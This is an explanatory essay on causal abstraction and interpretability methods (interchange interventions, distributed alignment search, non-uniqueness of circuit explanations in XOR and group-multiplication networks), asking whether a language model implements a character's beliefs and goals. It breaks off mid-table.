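# When one neural network fits several high-level models: non-uniqueness of causal abstractions and the existence of a particular character

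## What does it mean for a network to implement a model of a character?

Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed description of a system and a simpler one. It holds when a change to the simple description has the same effect as the matching change to the detailed one. Researchers use it to test whether a neural network carries out a small, readable algorithm. The same test could check whether anything in a language model's computation corresponds to the beliefs and wants that a character in its text seems to have. However, several incompatible descriptions often pass the test on the same network.

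### Language models and their characters

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict how a text continues. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns the probability of each possible token coming next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as a conditional distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). To produce text, a program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again. Developers make chat assistants by training a base model further, but the argument about characters starts from the base model.

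If a text is half a conversation between a detective and a suspect, the most likely continuations are things one of them would say. In *Simulators*, janus (2022) calls the network a simulator, a rule that carries a scene forward much as the laws of physics carry a physical state forward, and calls the characters that arise while it runs simulacra. The same network can continue the speech of characters with opposite goals, just as the same physics moves both rocks and people. On this view, the characters can have beliefs and goals, but none of them is the network, and their goals are not the network's goals.

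Shanahan and colleagues adopt the distinction and add that a model does not settle on one character in advance. They compare this to a game of twenty questions. A person picks an object at the start and sticks to it, whereas a language model generates each answer to fit the earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, so no object had been chosen at the start. A character may be unsettled in the same way, with the text so far compatible with many characters and the next-token probabilities spread across all of them. Shanahan and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether the network represents simulacra internally.

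A language model might produce a character's words without having any internal state that functions as a belief, just as a printed novel contains a character's words though the paper has no beliefs. Readers would then be reconstructing a person from the text. Or the network might contain a state that does function as a belief, one that depends on what the character has been through and, together with a goal, determines what she does next. We can't tell which is true from the sampled text alone, since both could produce the same sentences.

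In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles from an imagined encyclopedia with three types of author. Some believe a set of propositions A, some believe a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article contained ten propositions and had no author label. A linear readout of the network's state at the fifth token of an article recovered the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's initial state to the average state from A-type articles, it generated A-type propositions 89% of the time. The network as a whole does not represent a coherent set of beliefs, but a state inside it encodes an author's beliefs and influences the text. A character involves much more than one variable with three values, however. The steering result also shows only that the state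 affects the output, and further methods are needed to test whether it combines with other states as a belief combines with a goal.

### Causal models and the map between them

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of the others. An intervention overrides a variable's mechanism by holding the variable at a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes. The model then recomputes everything downstream.

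Take a character called Ruth and this prompt: "Ruth is sure the key is in the drawer. She wants the key, so she opens the". A competent model continues with "drawer". An agent-level model of Ruth is a causal model whose variables stand for her beliefs, goals and choices. A minimal one has three variables besides the words of the prompt:

- Belief is *drawer* or *box*, depending on where the prompt places the key in Ruth's mind.
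- Goal is *key* or *home*, depending on what the prompt gives as her wish.
- Action is the next word. If Goal is *key*, Action equals Belief. If Goal is *home*, Action is *door*.

A second prompt changes one word so that Ruth is now sure the key is in the box, and the expected continuation is "box". The model also covers cases that no prompt describes. If we keep the first prompt but set Belief to *box* by hand, Action becomes *box*. If we do the same with a prompt in which she wants to go home, Action stays at *door*, because her belief about the key doesn't affect how she leaves the house.

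The network is also a causal model, but a vast one. Its variables are its activations, the numbers it computes layer by layer between the prompt and the output probabilities. Its weights determine its mechanisms. Geiger and colleagues remark that, in a sense, we already know all the causal facts at this level, but they explain very little to a human reader.

An alignment map connects the two models. It assigns each high-level variable a group of activations, with no overlap between groups, and a function that computes the variable's value from that group. Activations that belong to no group are ignored. In Ruth's case the two ends of the map are obvious, since the prompt is the input and the word "drawer" in the output counts as Action = *drawer*. The researcher has to hypothesize which activations in between correspond to Belief and Goal, if any do, and test that hypothesis.

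Write N for the network, H for the agent-level model and τ for the translation that the map provides. H is a constructive abstraction of N under that map when, for every input x and every intervention i that the map can translate,

τ( N under i, run on x ) = H under τ(i), run on τ(x).

On the left side, we intervene in the network, run it and translate the result. On the right side, we first translate the input and the intervention, then intervene in the small model. Both must give the same state. For Ruth, forcing the Belief part of the network into its "box" condition and then reading off what the network does must give the same answer as setting Belief to *box* in the three-variable model.

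### Interchange interventions

In practice, nobody knows which activation values represent "box", so interchange interventions take them from another run of the network. The researcher runs the network on one prompt, the source, and copies the activations from the place where Belief is supposed to be. She then runs it on another prompt, the base, overwrites the activations in the same place with the copy, and lets the network finish. In the small model, she sets Belief to the value it has on the source prompt. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. If some hidden state stores the sum of the first two, then copying that state from a run on 4, 5, 6 into a run on 1, 3, 5 should make the network output 14, which is the 9 stored in the source run plus the final 5 in the base.

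For Ruth, let the drawer prompt be the base and the box prompt the source. The agent-level model predicts "box" after the swap. If the network also outputs "box", that is fairly weak evidence for the model, because the copied activations might encode the answer instead of the belief. A better source is the prompt in which Ruth is sure the key is in the box but wants to go home. Without a swap, that prompt leads to "door" and the base leads to "drawer". Copying only Belief from this source into the base should produce "box", which differs from both.

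Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps after which network and model agree. With m prompts, each of which can serve as base b or source s, there are m² swaps of a single variable, and

IIA = (1/m²) × Σ match(b, s),

where match(b, s) is 1 if the network's output after the swap translates to the value of Action that the model predicts, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose we have ten prompts about Ruth. The key is in the drawer in five of them and in the box in the other five. Ruth wants the key in five prompts and wants to go home in the other five. These prompts give 100 swaps of Belief. If the network's word matches the model's prediction in 91 of those swaps, IIA is 0.91.

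That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the predicted word changes in only 25 of the 100 swaps (5 × 5), those where Ruth wants the key in the base prompt and the source places the key somewhere else. In the other 75 the model predicts no change, so patching activations that have no influence on the output would score 0.75, provided the network handles the unaltered prompts correctly. A score of 0.91 could mean that 16 of the 25 informative swaps came out right. Geiger and colleagues define IIA relative to a probability distribution over interventions, and the choice of distribution matters. At one extreme, if base and source are always the same prompt, IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task and gives no information about the inside of the network.

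The score is also weaker than the definition it stands in for, because it compares only outputs, while constructive abstraction requires the inner variables to agree as well. If a network and a model both gave the same constant answer, the model could contain any inner machinery and still reach 100%. An IIA for a language model is also always an estimate from some chosen set of prompts, because no one can list every prompt about Ruth. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues can check all 6,561 pairs of base and source in a worked example with three shapes and four input slots, which has only 81 inputs.

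### Finding the variable: distributed alignment search

So far each variable has had its own neurons. A network can also spread a variable across several neurons, and a test that looks only at whole neurons can miss it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a network of two hidden units that computes whether two statements are both true. If the statements are "Ruth believes the key is in the box" and "Ruth wants the key", the output determines whether she opens the box. The weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each hidden unit holds a mixture of belief and goal. The network adds the two units, subtracts 1.8 and outputs yes if the result is positive.

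When Ruth wants the key but does not believe it is in the box, the two units have values −0.34 and 0.94. The network adds them and subtracts 1.8, which gives −1.2, and it outputs no. When she both wants the key and believes it is in the box, the values are 0.60 and 1.28, the total is 0.08, and the output is yes. Suppose we copy the first unit's value from the second case into the first. The small model predicts yes, because Ruth now has both the belief and the wish, but the network computes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26 and outputs no, so the test fails. If we instead rotate the pair of units back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is exactly the belief. Swapping that coordinate and undoing the rotation gives a total of 0.08, so the small model passes. The first test failed because it swapped a single unit instead of the coordinate that represents the belief.

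In a real network nobody knows the angle, and a layer may have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation from examples:

1. Run the network on a base prompt and a source prompt, and record the activations at a chosen layer and token.
2. Multiply both sets of activations by a rotation matrix R.
3. Overwrite some of the rotated base coordinates, say the first k, with the corresponding source coordinates.
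4. Multiply by the inverse of R, put the result back into the base run and let the network continue to its output.
5. Compare the output probabilities with the answer that the high-level model predicts, and adjust R by gradient descent so that the gap shrinks.

The procedure repeats over many pairs of prompts, adjusting only the map while the network's weights and the high-level model stay frozen. The researcher picks the layer and the number k. Restricting the map to rotations matters because an unrestricted map can match practically any network to any algorithm.

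Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a small network trained to compare two pairs of objects and report whether both pairs are equal or both unequal. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. DAS aligned that algorithm with the network at an IIA as high as 1.00, while a search over groups of whole neurons reached at most 0.60. They also tested a model that stores only the identity of the first object and computes everything else in the last step. Although this model gives the right answer on every input, its IIA never rose above 0.55, which is about chance. The test can therefore reject a model that predicts behaviour perfectly. A claim about a character in the computation needs such a test, because many stories about Ruth predict that she opens the drawer.

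Their other experiment used a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. DAS found a perfect match for a variable recording whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A second rotation then split this supposed variable almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word. The network was storing the pair of words at that point and had not yet computed the relation between them. Similarly, a set of directions that appears to encode Ruth's belief could encode only the place name the text last mentioned.

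### The proposed criterion

This framework makes the question about Ruth testable. The proposed criterion is that a character exists in the computation, and not only in the sampled text, if an agent-level model of that character is a causal abstraction of the network.

Two published proposals come close to answering this question. Andreas describes the people who wrote a training corpus as agents whose beliefs and desires give rise to intentions, which in turn give rise to utterances. He expects a language model to form internal counterparts of these variables. To check, he suggests showing that the counterparts causally affect the output in the same way as the variables do in the agent model, and he cites earlier work on causal abstraction for the method. He uses "belief" in a modest sense, which he compares to the sense in which a robot's motion planner has beliefs and goals.

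In *Heads or Tails*, Simmons (2025) hypothesizes more generally that a system simulates something for an observer if the observer's causal model of that thing is a causal abstraction of the system. His example is a language model simulating a fair coin. The observer has three prompts that ask for a toss, and reads the tokens "Heads" and "Tails" as the two outcomes. The simulation succeeds if these outcomes have the distribution the observer expects of a coin. Simmons assumes the hypothesis and puts off arguing for it. His map covers only prompts and output tokens, so a lookup table with the right probabilities would also count as a simulation. That seems fine for a coin, and for his purpose of saying when an observer may speak of simulation, but for Ruth it would leave the original question unanswered. The criterion for characters therefore needs a map that also covers the activations between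 prompt and output, as Andreas's suggestion does.

For Ruth, the criterion requires one place in the network for Belief and another for Goal. Swapping the value at either place, or at both together, must change the next word as the three-variable model predicts. A network trained on ordinary text is unlikely to match these predictions perfectly, so in practice we would judge how closely it matches, and the criterion sets no threshold. Tests of roughly this kind are feasible on large models. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues used causal abstraction to study how Llama-3-70B-Instruct tracks what characters in short stories believe.

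The criterion requires at least one agent-level model to pass, but more than one can. The network that satisfies the three-variable model of Ruth may also satisfy another model of the same behaviour, with different variables in different parts of the network, and both would pass under the criterion as it stands.

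## When do two high-level models of one network conflict?

Many of the models that can pass alongside Ruth's three-variable model don't conflict with it. One might leave out Goal, for instance, and describe only how Ruth's belief affects what she does. The claim that Ruth exists in the computation is in doubt only if two passing models can't both be right about the network.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines two explanations as conflicting if they share an explanatory goal and a strategy of simplification but propose different computational abstractions. The goal in the study is to explain the input-output behaviour of one trained network. The strategy covers the level of detail and the standard an explanation has to meet. A computational abstraction consists of an algorithm, the part of the network that carries it out, and the map from activations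 in that part to the values of the algorithm's variables. Explanations with different goals or levels of detail can therefore coexist.

### Models that can both be right

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a circuit on which the cases are easy to check. The circuit performs the task from the earlier experiment with pairs of objects, which is to report whether the pairs are either both equal or both unequal. The inputs A1, A2, A3 and A4 are each 0 or 1. An XNOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 when they differ. One gate compares A1 with A2 to give B1, another compares A3 with A4 to give B2, and a third compares B1 with B2 to give the answer, C.

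They also write out the weights of a neural network with thirteen variables: four inputs, two rows of four hidden units, and an output. The circuit is a constructive abstraction of this network. B1 corresponds to the first two units of the first row and equals 1 when they have the same value. The second row corresponds to nothing in the circuit. The circuit doesn't conflict with the network, because it only leaves out detail.

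If we next drop B2 and compute the second comparison in C directly from A3 and A4, we get a coarser model. It passes whenever the circuit does, since every intervention on it is also an intervention on the circuit with the same effect. If we drop B1 as well, only a table of inputs and answers remains, which passes on any network that gets the task right. These models differ in their level of detail, so they do not conflict under the definition. Coarser models also pass more easily, so a coarse model of Ruth that passes is weaker evidence that she exists than a fine one that passes.

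Suppose one researcher keeps only B1 and another keeps only B2. Each explains the same behaviour with a single inner variable, but not the same one. Read literally, the definition makes this a conflict, yet both researchers are right, because the full circuit contains both variables. The definition seems to need a further condition, that two models conflict only if no finer model that passes includes them both. Méloux and colleagues hardly need this condition for their algorithms, since each algorithm is a complete set of logic gates from input to output. It matters for Ruth because one study might look for her belief and another for her goal.

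The combined model still needs testing, because Belief and Goal could each pass alone while using overlapping activations. In that case, no alignment map could give each its own group of activations.

### Different algorithms and different places

Méloux and colleagues trained small networks to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm computes "at least one input is 1" and "the inputs are not both 1", then combines them with AND. Another computes "only the first is 1" and "only the second is 1", then combines them with OR. Both give the right answer on all four possible inputs. Changing the input from 1, 0 to 0, 1 leaves the first algorithm's intermediate values the same but swaps the second's, so only the second algorithm's intermediate values record which input was 1.

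These two algorithms conflict under the definition, and they also meet the extra condition if none of their inner variables feeds another. Suppose a network had all four variables and computed its answer from them alone. If the first algorithm is right, setting "at least one" to 0 on the input 1, 0 must make the answer 0. If the second is right, setting "only the first" to 1 on the input 0, 0 must make the answer 1. But these two interventions leave the four variables with the same values, so the network would have to give two different answers from one state. A finer model could include both algorithms only if some of the variables fed others. Even so, Méloux and colleagues found a small network on which both algorithms passed perfectly.

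The definition also counts it as a conflict when one algorithm passes at two different places in the network, which is stricter than necessary. A network may compute Ruth's belief at the word "drawer" and copy it to a later position before choosing the next word. A swap at either position would then change her action as predicted, and a finer model with two belief variables, the second copying the first, would include both findings. Two parallel copies are less likely to pass separately, because a swap at one would leave them with different values. Places that overlap are a problem, such as two groups of neurons in one layer that share some members. The two models then give incompatible accounts of which activations hold the belief, and an alignment map cannot assign the shared neurons to two variables.

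### A one-to-one recoding

Geiger and colleagues compare the first circuit with a second, in which D1 compares A1 with A2, just as B1 did, but D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs and C copies D2. The rule B1 = D1 and B2 = XNOR(D1, D2), with the inputs and C unchanged, turns the values of the second circuit into those of the first. The rule is one-to-one because it can be reversed, with D1 = B1 and D2 = XNOR(B1, B2). The first circuit is therefore a translation of the second. The table shows the rule applied to two inputs.

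| A1, A2 | A3, A4 | B1 | B2 | C | D1 | D2 | XNOR(D1, D2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last column matches B2 in both rows. B2 stays 0 because the second pair is unequal in each, whereas D2 changes because it holds the final answer.

The two circuits respond differently to interventions. In the first row, setting B1 to 0 in the first circuit makes both comparisons "unequal", so C changes from 0 to 1. Setting D1 to 0 in the second circuit has no effect on C, which depends only on D2. To get the same result there, we have to hold D1 at 0 and also give D2 a new rule, which is to output 1 if A3 and A4 differ and to ignore A1 and A2. If B2 had already been fixed at 0, this new rule would also be wrong, and D2 would need the constant value 1. Conversely, setting D2 to 1 is a single change in the second circuit,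 but in the first it means replacing B2's comparison with a copy of B1.

Whether the circuits conflict depends on what a researcher may do to the network. Suppose a device is wired like the second circuit. If the researcher may only overwrite values, the first circuit fails, because B1 and B2 each need a separate part of the device that influences the output, and only D2 feeds the output. If she may also replace mechanisms according to the recoding, the first circuit passes perfectly. Geiger and colleagues allow any one-to-one recoding in their basic condition for implementing an algorithm. They have good reason to allow some, since distributed alignment search learns a rotation, which is a recoding, but the recoding between these two circuits is not a rotation. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, find no consensus on which of several closely related notions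 of causal abstraction suits which situation.

Geiger and colleagues lean towards the permissive answer. A recoded model still correctly predicts what would happen under each intervention and shows how to control the system, which is what they want from a causal explanation. They grant, though, that many people would deny that a device wired like the second circuit carries out the first algorithm. They explain this intuition by what we expect to happen in new cases. Suppose a child can match pairs of shapes with pairs of faces, and we explain this by the first circuit. We then expect the child to manage pairs of arrows as well, by feeding "up" and "down" into the same second comparison. This is reasonable only if the comparison is a working part of how the child solves the task. If the comparison exists only as a variable in an elaborate recoding, we have little reason to expect the child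 to manage the arrows.

Méloux and colleagues compare this kind of rivalry with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but give identical predictions. The two circuits likewise agree about what happens under every pair of matching interventions but disagree about which variables the device has. That disagreement hardly matters to somebody who only wants to control the device. But the claim about Ruth is that certain variables are present, so for this claim two models that recode each other do conflict, at least when the recoding mixes variables together as this one does.

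Some pairs of algorithms aren't related by a recoding. In the first XOR algorithm, one of the four combinations of inner values produces the output 1, and in the second, three of the four do. A one-to-one recoding of the inner values that preserves the output can't change that number, so it can't turn one algorithm into the other.

### A gate that computes both AND and OR

The simplest recoding only swaps the names of a variable's values. Méloux and colleagues treat explanations that differ only by such a swap as one, to avoid counting trivial variants. But such swaps have puzzled philosophers of computation for decades. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, trace the idea to the engineer Ralph Slutz in about 1950. They describe an electronic gate whose two inputs and one output can each be low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high (1.0 to 1.5 volts).

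| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means true | If low means true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| low | high | low | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| high | low | low | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| high | high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |

The fourth column is the truth table of AND, and the fifth is that of OR. Nothing about the gate itself gives a reason to prefer one labelling over the other. A function avoids this ambiguity only if swapping true and false in all its inputs and outputs leaves it unchanged, as with negation. Four of the sixteen two-input functions have this property, but by Fresco and colleagues' formula, only one in 65,536 five-input functions does.

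Shagrir (2001), in *Content, Computation and Externalism*, built a related puzzle by grouping voltages instead of renaming them. His device has two gates that respond differently to three ranges: below 2.5 volts, 2.5 to 5, and 5 to 10. If everything below 5 volts counts as 0, one gate is AND and the other is XOR, and together they add two one-digit binary numbers. If only voltages below 2.5 count as 0, both gates are OR. By the earlier tests this is a mild case, because both descriptions are coarser versions of one model with three values per variable. Shagrir anticipates this answer and rejects it, arguing that we would call two adding devices computationally equivalent without asking whether each also has some finer structure. He holds that the relevant structure is the one that underlies the task, and that the content of the device's states (what they represent) determines which structure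 that is.

Shagrir applies the same answer to the renaming puzzle in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, a later comment on the philosopher Frances Egan. He imagines a gate between two pressure sensors and a mechanical arm, this time with a high output whenever either input is high. If high voltage represents pressure, the arm moves when either sensor detects pressure, and OR explains the movement. If low voltage represents pressure, the arm moves only when both sensors detect it, and AND explains the movement. The gate is physically the same in both arrangements, so Shagrir concludes that facts outside it determine which function it computes. Egan agrees that outside facts affect what the gate does, but in her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* she denies that they are facts about representation. She considers them ordinary causal facts about which voltages reach the gate, and she thinks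 that the gate's response to each voltage settles what it computes. Her reply accounts for the gate's physical behaviour but not for why OR better explains one arm and AND the other, which is a problem for her only if the choice of logical function is part of the computation.

Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation without representation*, accepts that consequence. He identifies a gate computationally by its pattern of voltages, not by its logical function. This distinguishes the gate in the table from its mirror image, whose output is high whenever either input is high, even though each can serve as an AND gate. Dewhurst acknowledges that, on this view, a device that distinguishes three voltage ranges is computationally different from one that distinguishes two, even if both add. He also acknowledges that, taken to its extreme, the view might imply that no two physical devices compute the same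 thing. Fresco and colleagues object that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would no longer compute the same function.

*Miscomputing Individualistically* sets out another mechanistic reply. On this view, voltages belong in different groups when the parts of the mechanism respond to them differently. That gives Shagrir's device three values instead of two, but it doesn't settle whether a two-range gate computes AND or OR, because the gate responds in the same way however we label its voltages.

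Fresco and colleagues accept that there is often no fact about which function a device computes when we consider it alone. They think a scientist should then look at what surrounds the device, rather than report that it computes "AND or OR", because that report is less informative than either answer and ends the inquiry too early. Their example is a neuron that helps locusts avoid approaching objects. Its cell body adds the signals it receives, but if those signals are logarithms, the same process multiplies the underlying quantities. Anything that determines whether the neuron is adding or multiplying must therefore lie outside the cell body.

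Part of this puzzle doesn't arise for language models. The gate can be read as AND or OR because we can exchange the labels on its inputs and its output together. When we test Ruth's model, the prompt and the next word are already words, so the labels at both ends are fixed. If the gate's labels were fixed too, AND and OR would describe different behaviour, and at most one of them would fit. They would then not share a goal, which the definition of a conflict requires.

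The meanings of the inner variables' values are not fixed in this way. In the comparison circuit, we can let B1 = 1 stand for "unequal" if we also change C's rule from XNOR to XOR, and nobody would think the circuit had changed. If we swap *drawer* and *box* in Ruth's Belief and adjust the rule for Action to match, every prediction about her next word stays the same, but in the model she now believes the key is in the box while she opens the drawer to get it.

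## How many conflicting models can a small network satisfy?

Méloux and colleagues counted the explanations that fit a single network, using networks small enough to try every candidate. Their main example, trained to compute XOR, has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output. On a larger network, a researcher usually reports one explanation that fits and cannot check all the others.

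### Two directions of search

Researchers can first look for a circuit, a part of the network that can perform the task without the rest. They test a candidate by deleting all the other connections, and they call it perfect if its answers match the full network's on all four inputs. They then interpret the circuit by deciding which of each unit's activations count as 0 and which as 1, and naming the logic gate that the unit computes under that reading.

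One unit can often be read in several ways. Suppose a hidden unit adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The unit is an OR gate if activations above 0.5 count as 1, and an AND gate if only those above 1.5 do. With the AND reading, the gates after it have to be relabeled to fit. This is the same problem as Shagrir's puzzle about voltage ranges, but in a trained network.

The other direction is to start from an algorithm and look for groups of units that could correspond to its variables, as in the test of Ruth's model. A mapping is perfect if its IIA is 100%, and minimal if it contains no smaller perfect mapping. Without the minimality condition, adding idle units to a working group would be enough to create new mappings.

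### The counts for one XOR network

A network of this shape has 18 connections, so there are 262,144 ways to keep some and delete the rest. In one that computes one of the simplest logical functions, Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation.

For the search that starts from algorithms, they tried only two candidates, and both passed. Between them the two had 159 perfect minimal mappings, so at least one of them fits the network in 80 or more ways. The candidates are the two XOR algorithms from the discussion of conflict, written out here row by row:

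| Inputs | At least one | Not both | AND of these two | Only the first | Only the second | OR of these two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the base is 1, 0 and the source is 0, 1. Copying "at least one" from source to base leaves the answer at 1, because that variable is 1 in both runs. Copying "only the first" replaces a 1 with a 0, so the answer has to change to 0. The two swaps require different answers in six of the 16 pairs of base and source. The same group of units therefore can't represent both variables with a perfect score, and the same is true of any other pair with one variable from each algorithm. Each algorithm needs its own groups of units. With six hidden units, there are 602 ways to give two variables separate groups.

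The test does reject some formulas. Méloux and colleagues tried 56 candidates on a second example network, and only four fitted. But because more than one fitted, the test still doesn't identify which algorithm the network uses.

These totals overstate the amount of conflict. Some of the 159 mappings may pick out copies of one algorithm in different parts of the network, and some of the interpretations differ only in where they draw the line between 0 and 1. Even allowing for this, two different algorithms remain, and we can't tell from the counts alone whether a finer model of this network could include both. Either way, in Ruth's case, we would learn very little from a perfect score for the three-variable model about whether an untested rival would also get one.

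### Wider layers, more tasks and smaller circuits

The number of explanations grows quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for one direction of search and from 8 to 3,700 for the other. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping.

Training one network on several tasks at once, up to four, reduced the number of conflicting models it satisfied. This is plausibly because units that serve several outputs have to keep more facts about the input separate, which rules out some interpretations. Language models perform many tasks, so this is the study's most encouraging result for anyone hoping to find a single model of Ruth, though applying it to language models is a large extrapolation from four logical functions. Preferring the sparsest circuits,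 a common rule of thumb, did not single out one explanation.

They also found 3,209 circuits in a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, so finding many circuits is not limited to logic tasks with four possible inputs.

### How far the result carries

Language models are much larger than even the MNIST network, and nobody can enumerate all their explanations. The small-scale results also don't show whether a language model would have more or fewer, since the count rises with width but falls with extra tasks. Later studies have therefore had to look for particular kinds of alternative explanations.

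*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports such alternatives in Pythia, a family of open language models, at up to 1.4 billion parameters. Varying the inputs while keeping the task fixed led to circuits that had different structures but were interchangeable. This is a fairly mild form of non-uniqueness, because the circuits differ in their parts but do the same thing. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured whether its own set of circuits were interchangeable and found that they were not, so it isn't safe to assume that non-uniqueness is generally this mild.

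*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) comes closest to an enumeration. It takes neuron groups like those reported in circuit studies, from three families of pre-trained models answering ordinary questions, and tests every subset of each group. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This suggests testing Ruth on prompts where the model strongly favours one next word. The study also compared two standard ways of disabling a neuron, setting it to zero and giving it a value from another input, and their results for the same neurons disagreed completely.

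All three studies concern which parts of a language model matter for a behaviour. Méloux and colleagues showed two rival algorithms passing on the same network for XOR, but none of these studies shows this for a language model.

Another objection is that a stricter test might reject some of the 159 mappings, because IIA, as Méloux and colleagues concede, does not fully implement causal abstraction. But the 85 perfect circuits do not depend on IIA, and any study of Ruth in a language model would have to rely on IIA or a similar test.

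### A dispute over trained networks

Researchers have also arrived at rival accounts without systematically searching for them. Two teams trained the same kind of network, with one hidden layer, to combine shuffles of five objects. The network receives two of the 120 possible shuffles, *a* and *b*, and has to name the single shuffle *ab* that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Together, the 120 shuffles form a group that mathematicians call S₅.

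Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained the networks with matrices. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(g) to every shuffle g so that multiplying matrices matches combining shuffles: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On their account, the network works in three steps:

1. It looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Its hidden layer multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. It scores each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c. The trace is largest when c is the right answer, because the product is then the identity matrix.

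In their main network, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. One is a single number that records whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of two-object swaps. The other, the standard representation, uses 4 × 4 matrices. When they removed the standard representation's ρ(ab) from the hidden layer, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing. They concluded that all their networks, trained on seven groups with two architectures, implement this algorithm.

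Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and disagreed. In their account, each neuron adds a number that depends on one shuffle to a number that depends on the other, and each number is the same for every shuffle in a block. For example, we can sort the 120 shuffles into five blocks of 24 by where they send item 1, or by which item they send to place 5. Mathematicians call these blocks cosets.

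Suppose the shuffle that acts first sends item 1 to place 2 and contributes −2. If the other shuffle moves the contents of place 2 to place 5, it contributes 2, and the sum is 0. If it moves the contents of place 1 to place 5 instead, it contributes 4, and the sum is 2. The sum is 0 exactly when the two shuffles together take item 1 to place 5. A neuron that fires when the sum is positive therefore shows that item 1 does not end up in place 5, and a second neuron with the signs reversed does the same when the sum is negative. Sums of this kind for all 25 pairings of an item with a place identify the combined shuffle.

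Stander and colleagues found that over 99.2% of the neurons in their 228 networks showed some concentration on cosets. Removing the neurons that showed none left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks trained on S₅. They found no sign that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, except when the matrices are single numbers. They also argued that the coset and matrix-multiplication algorithms can't be equivalent, because S₅ has 156 subgroups, each with its own cosets, but far fewer irreducible representations, from which all other representations are built.

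For the standard representation, however, the values that the two accounts assign to the product *ab* are recodings of each other, and the accounts disagree about how the network computes them. We can write a shuffle as a 5 × 5 table of items and places, with a 1 where the item goes to the place and a 0 elsewhere. The 25 entries are the yes-or-no facts in the coset account. The standard representation is the same table with a constant part taken out, so we can work out either from the other.

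### Partial accounts of one mechanism

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that, in all the networks they examined, each neuron both used a single irreducible representation and was concentrated on cosets. They traced both properties to a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices permute among themselves. For the standard representation, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A complete circuit needs a neuron for each ordered pair of these vectors, or 25 neurons.

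This also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size, a result that had puzzled the researchers. The smallest suitable set for that other representation has ten vectors, so its circuit needs 100 neurons.

The two earlier accounts conflict as published because they attribute algorithms with different inner steps to the whole network. Their observations about individual neurons are compatible, and Wu and colleagues prove that the two observed properties together are equivalent to the description Wu and colleagues give of a neuron's input weights. Both earlier accounts were incomplete. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain the step that multiplies the matrices. Stander and colleagues claimed to have completely reverse engineered the networks, but their account is consistent with many choices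 of weights, some of which would perform badly, and it omits a bias term that the networks contain. The dispute is therefore weaker evidence for non-uniqueness than the XOR result, where two complete algorithms passed the same test on one network.

Wu and colleagues checked how much each explanation covers by turning it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for the network without running the network on every input. Across 100 networks trained on S₅, the coset explanation guaranteed 0%. Their own explanation guaranteed an average of 50.4%, with nearly 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the rest. They claim to understand only about half of the networks. They also warn that a poor guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a program involves additional choices.

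They also repeated the interventions that Stander and colleagues had offered in support of cosets, this time on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, that group has no subgroups that could supply useful cosets, so the coset algorithm can't be at work. The results came out much the same:

| Intervention | Accuracy on S₅ (Stander and colleagues) | Accuracy modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
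|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
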